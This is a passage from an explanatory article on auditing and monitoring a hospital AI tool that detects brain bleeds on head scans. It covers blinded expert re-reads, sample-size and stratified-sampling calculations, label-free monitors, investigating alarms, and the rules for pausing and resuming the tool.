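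How often clinicians and AI tools make the same errors is uncertain. Amoei and colleagues cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) compares two AI agents on 82,332 cases in a triage task. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent, and 57.2% of the combined system's errors occurred where the agents agreed. Two AI agents may well share more errors than a radiologist and an AI. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, only two of 197 hip fractures were missed by both the radiologist and the AI.

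Amoei and colleagues propose measuring how often clinicians and the AI are wrong on the same cases before launch, by recording each clinician's diagnosis before they see the AI's. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a tool if this overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent rate, and treating the audit as too small if its confidence interval includes that limit. They calculate that a clinician and AI with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. Most hospitals could therefore use the method to spot a large overlap but not to rule out a moderate one.

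### Why the auditors must be blinded

The auditors shouldn't see the AI's output or the original report, since either could lead them to repeat an error. They also shouldn't know which period a scan comes from. In the invented hospital, two neuroradiologists read each sampled scan separately, and a third settles disagreements. Follow-up scans and operation notes can help decide difficult cases, but the patients who have them are not typical.

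Experts who audit an AI tool without blinding may overlook errors that the AI and the clinicians share. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) describes a Moscow programme in which experts re-read 80 random head scans a month for each of three AI tools. Among 1,101 bleeds, radiologists missed 12 and the AI missed 45. No bleed was missed by both, which the researchers call complete complementarity. But the experts could see both the AI's results and the radiologists' reports, and they may have looked less hard when neither had reported a bleed.

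The absence of shared misses is also weak evidence that the errors complement each other. If the two sets of errors were independent, we would expect only about 0.5 shared misses (12 × 45 / 1,101) and would see none about 61% of the time. The monthly random sample is still a good feature because it includes cases where the AI and clinician agreed.

### How many scans to re-read

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power). For a one-sided test, the number of patients with a bleed is approximately

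n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)²

which comes to 69. At 5% prevalence, finding 69 bleeds takes about 1,380 random scans, or seven weeks of everything the hospital does. With the Moscow programme's 80 scans a month, it would take about 17 months. Moscow's sample contained far more bleeds, 32% of scans.

The alarm would go off at 12 or more missed bleeds out of 69. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss at least that many about 4% of the time. A tool with 80% sensitivity would do so about 75% of the time, which is slightly less than the formula gives because the number of misses must be a whole number.

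The formula also treats the 90% baseline as exact. If the hospital has to estimate sensitivity from a sample in both periods, it needs about 157 bleeds in each. Measuring sensitivity precisely takes even more bleeds. Khoruzhaya and colleagues calculated that they needed 864 for a margin of 2 percentage points.

Random sampling spends most of the experts' time on scans that everyone called clear. In a stratified sample, the hospital divides the scans into groups, samples some groups more heavily, and then weights the results to undo the imbalance:

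estimated bleeds in a group = bleeds found × (scans in the group / scans re-read)

| | Scans in the year | Scans to re-read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 446 | 50 | 8.9 |
| AI positive, radiologist negative | 104 | 104 | 1 |
| AI negative, radiologist positive | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Both negative | 9,390 | 700 | 13.4 |

This takes 914 readings, or about 18 a week, a third fewer than the random sample requires. Each bleed that the auditors find among the 700 agreed negatives represents about 13 bleeds. At the baseline rate, they will usually find none or one. If they find three, estimated sensitivity drops to about 85%, below the alarm limit of 85.5%.

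If the true sensitivity is 90%, about 4% of audits raise a false alarm. If sensitivity falls to 80% and radiologists also miss all 50 of the additional cases the AI misses, the audit raises an alarm about 82% of the time. If radiologists catch all 50, an alarm is almost certain because the experts re-read every disagreement.

Re-reading only 100 agreed negatives would be too few, because finding no bleeds among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 280 missed bleeds a year. Averaging results over the whole year could also hide a late fall in performance, so the hospital should re-read scans every week and look at the recent results separately.

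Using the tool's scores to choose which cases to re-read can save more work. Suppose 1,000 of the agreed negatives scored just below the threshold, and these include eight of the ten shared misses. Re-reading 350 of these and 350 of the others, then weighting the results to account for the different sampling rates, gives an estimate of the number of shared misses with roughly half the variance of one from 700 cases chosen at random.

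*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a more general version on six datasets, most of them not medical. This version divides cases into groups and, within each group, uses the model's scores to give likely errors a higher chance of selection. On a breast cancer dataset, random sampling would have needed about 65% more verified cases to match the precision this method reached with 50. Using the scores without the groups was slightly worse than random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits, however, the scores alone did better than the combined method.

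As long as every scan has some chance of selection, misleading scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. This matters because a deteriorated tool may no longer give borderline scores to the scans it gets wrong.

### Monitoring with few labels

A verified answer for a case is called a label. Several methods try to detect deterioration with few or no new labels.

Stanford's ensemble monitor runs five other AI models on each head scan and counts how many agree with the commercial tool. Its developers tested it on 2,919 scans. The published counts match the study's totals only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the tool's output, and on that reading the tool missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds. In 117 of those (22%), all five models also classified the scan as clear, so the monitor would have increased the radiologist's confidence in a wrong result.

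The monitor's value also depends on prevalence. In the table, the gain is the relative improvement in accuracy that would result if radiologists corrected every wrong output the monitor marked as doubtful. False alarms are correct outputs it marked as doubtful.

| Prevalence | Tool positive: gain | Tool positive: false alarms | Tool negative: gain | Tool negative: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
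| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

At the hypothetical hospital's 5%, the monitor would help radiologists reject false flags but do little to reduce missed bleeds. These gains are a best case, since real radiologists wouldn't correct every error.

The developers suggest tracking how much the models agree over time, which could reveal a change before any new labels arrive. However, they trained the five models on 18,370 labelled scans, and the benefit of more data began to level off only after about 10,000. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that performance differed by gender, age and race. A small hospital would need someone else to build such a monitor, and should then check it on its own patients.

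A second approach estimates accuracy from the tool's own confidence. If a tool gives each of 100 unflagged scans a 2% probability of bleeding, and those probabilities are right, about two bleeds have gone unflagged. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and Mobarak I., 2026) presents MOVAL, which first adjusts the confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident and rare conditions make this worse. The paper reports accurate estimates on natural and medical images after changes in how the images were acquired.

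Estimating performance from a tool's confidence depends on calibration, which can get worse over time. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven acute kidney injury models whose calibration worsened over nine years, although their ranking of patients stayed stable. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang (2026) moved chest X-ray models from one dataset to another, and their AUROC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Recalibrating them on the original data made them more confident in their wrong answers in all four combinations of model and disease. An estimate based on confidence can therefore improve while the tool gets worse. If a new scanner made bleeds look fainter and lowered their scores, the estimated number of missed bleeds could fall even as the tool missed more of them.

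Dolin and colleagues argue for formal tests with known error rates. They separate two questions that a dashboard can easily confuse. The first is whether the data have changed, which a hospital can often test without labels by comparing old and new inputs. The second is whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance:

no alarm: old performance − new performance ≤ tolerance

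alarm: old performance − new performance > tolerance

With thousands of scans, a test for changes in the data will detect even a shift in average patient age that has no effect on the tool. The performance test has a tolerance because a statistically significant fall of half a percentage point may not matter to patients.

But a tolerance greatly increases the number of bleeds the test needs. If the hospital tolerates a fall of 5 points from 90%, it has to distinguish 80% from 85% instead of from 90%. That takes about 342 bleeds, or more than eight months of scans at this hospital, instead of 69. A fixed minimum, such as 85%, is simpler to explain and leads to the same calculation.

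Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that testing performance still requires labels. Their tests assume that the cases within each period are independent and come from the same population. Repeat scans of one patient or a gradual change within a period would violate these assumptions. With many inputs, the tests need more data and can miss real shifts. The paper covers predictive tools, not generative ones such as language models.

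The paper favors this approach over models that update themselves continuously, mainly because such models need frequent labels and make it hard to establish which version produced an error. For the invented hospital, the label-free methods are best used to decide when to bring the audit forward. They can't replace the audit, because each can fail when the tool does.

### Investigating an alarm

The hospital checks the cheapest and quickest explanations first.

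| Order | What to check | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data feed | Missing, late or duplicate results, renamed scan types, changes in how the hospital extracts reports | Same day |
| 2. Equipment and versions | Scanner upgrades, tool updates, thresholds, flags for each scanner | Two days |
| 3. Patients | Route of arrival, age, severity, season, standardised rates | One week |
| 4. Staff and workflow | New readers, shifts, when and where the flag appears, training | Two weeks |
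| 5. Accuracy | Blinded re-reading of the affected cases | One month |

The date a change began is often the best clue to its cause. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual decline from sudden failure, which a single corrupted or unusual input can cause. A jump in a measure on a particular day suggests a software change, while a slide over a year is more likely to reflect changes in patients or habits.

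In the quarter when standardised acceptance fell to 67%, the logs show that results arrived on time and that no scanner or software version had changed. Staff run the tool on 200 stored scans from before launch and get the same outputs as before, so the tool is probably unchanged. Inpatients now supply 60% of the flags because of the new ward, but that doesn't explain why radiologists rejected about 17 of 55 emergency flags when they would normally reject five or six.

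Staff then break down the 17 rejected scans by reader and time. Suppose 12 came from night shifts, which an outside reading company took over that quarter. The change of readers is a plausible cause, but the breakdown doesn't show who was right. The neuroradiologists therefore re-read all 55 emergency flags, a sample from the previous quarter and some unflagged night scans. If they find bleeding in ten of the 17 rejected scans, the new readers are dismissing real bleeds. If they find it in only one, the new readers may be better at recognising false flags, and the earlier readers may have accepted too many.

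The investigation shouldn't stop at the first thing that changed. A proposed cause should explain the timing and most of the size of the change, and the change should be absent where the cause is absent. Here, acceptance on day shifts should have stayed near 90%.

If the readers are at fault, more training may not be enough. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI still lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong advice. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that an independent second clinician review disagreements. For brain bleeds, the hospital would have to check that these steps didn't delay treatment.

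### Who can pause the tool, and what must happen before it resumes

Some problems are too dangerous to leave until all five steps are complete. The plan should name the people who can pause the tool without the vendor's consent, including deputies for nights and weekends.

| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Results attached to the wrong patient, or serious harm that the tool may have contributed to | Pause at once | Radiologist on duty or IT lead |
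| Flags outside the limits, with no explanation after two days | Hide the outputs and keep recording them | Clinical lead for the tool |
| Audit sensitivity below the limit | Pause or restrict use within a week | Clinical lead, with the hospital's AI committee |
| Acceptance outside the limits | Investigate, with the tool still on | Clinical lead |

Reports of harm would be a poor substitute for these triggers. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that staff report few of the adverse events involving medical devices. For tools that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, they suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays.

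Pausing the tool can also cause harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that turning off an AI that routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard, and recommends checking the fallback beforehand. If the invented hospital's tool moves suspected bleeds to the top of the queue, the department needs another way to identify urgent scans and should practise it before launch. A partial pause may be safer if the problem affects only one scanner or group of patients.

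Before the tool resumes, the hospital needs to know what went wrong and to see evidence that the correction works. If scans had stopped reaching the tool, a few days of complete results may be enough. If accuracy had fallen, the hospital should require evidence that sensitivity is above a minimum, such as 80%. The vendor's assurance is not enough, and neither is an audit that merely fails to show that sensitivity is below 90%, as the original alarm required.

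With 69 bleeds, that means no more than eight misses. A tool with only 80% sensitivity would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The alarm rule was 12 or more misses, so a tool that misses nine, ten or eleven would neither trigger an alarm nor qualify to resume. Even a tool whose sensitivity is back at 90% would fail about a quarter of the time, and the hospital would then need a larger sample.

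Collecting 69 bleeds from new patients would take seven weeks. The hospital can get a quicker answer by running the corrected tool on stored scans with confirmed bleeds, provided the scans come from the current scanners and the vendor did not use them to make the correction. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that a test set stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions. The stored scans exclude bleeds that everyone missed, so the result will be somewhat too favourable.

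The hospital then runs the tool in shadow mode on current patients for at least four weeks to check that its flag rate is within the limits on every scanner. The clinical lead and someone who had no part in the correction both approve the restart. They write down in advance which results would make them pause the tool again. After a new version or a confirmed accuracy problem, the hospital also repeats the blinded audit, including the agreed cases, without waiting for the yearly date.
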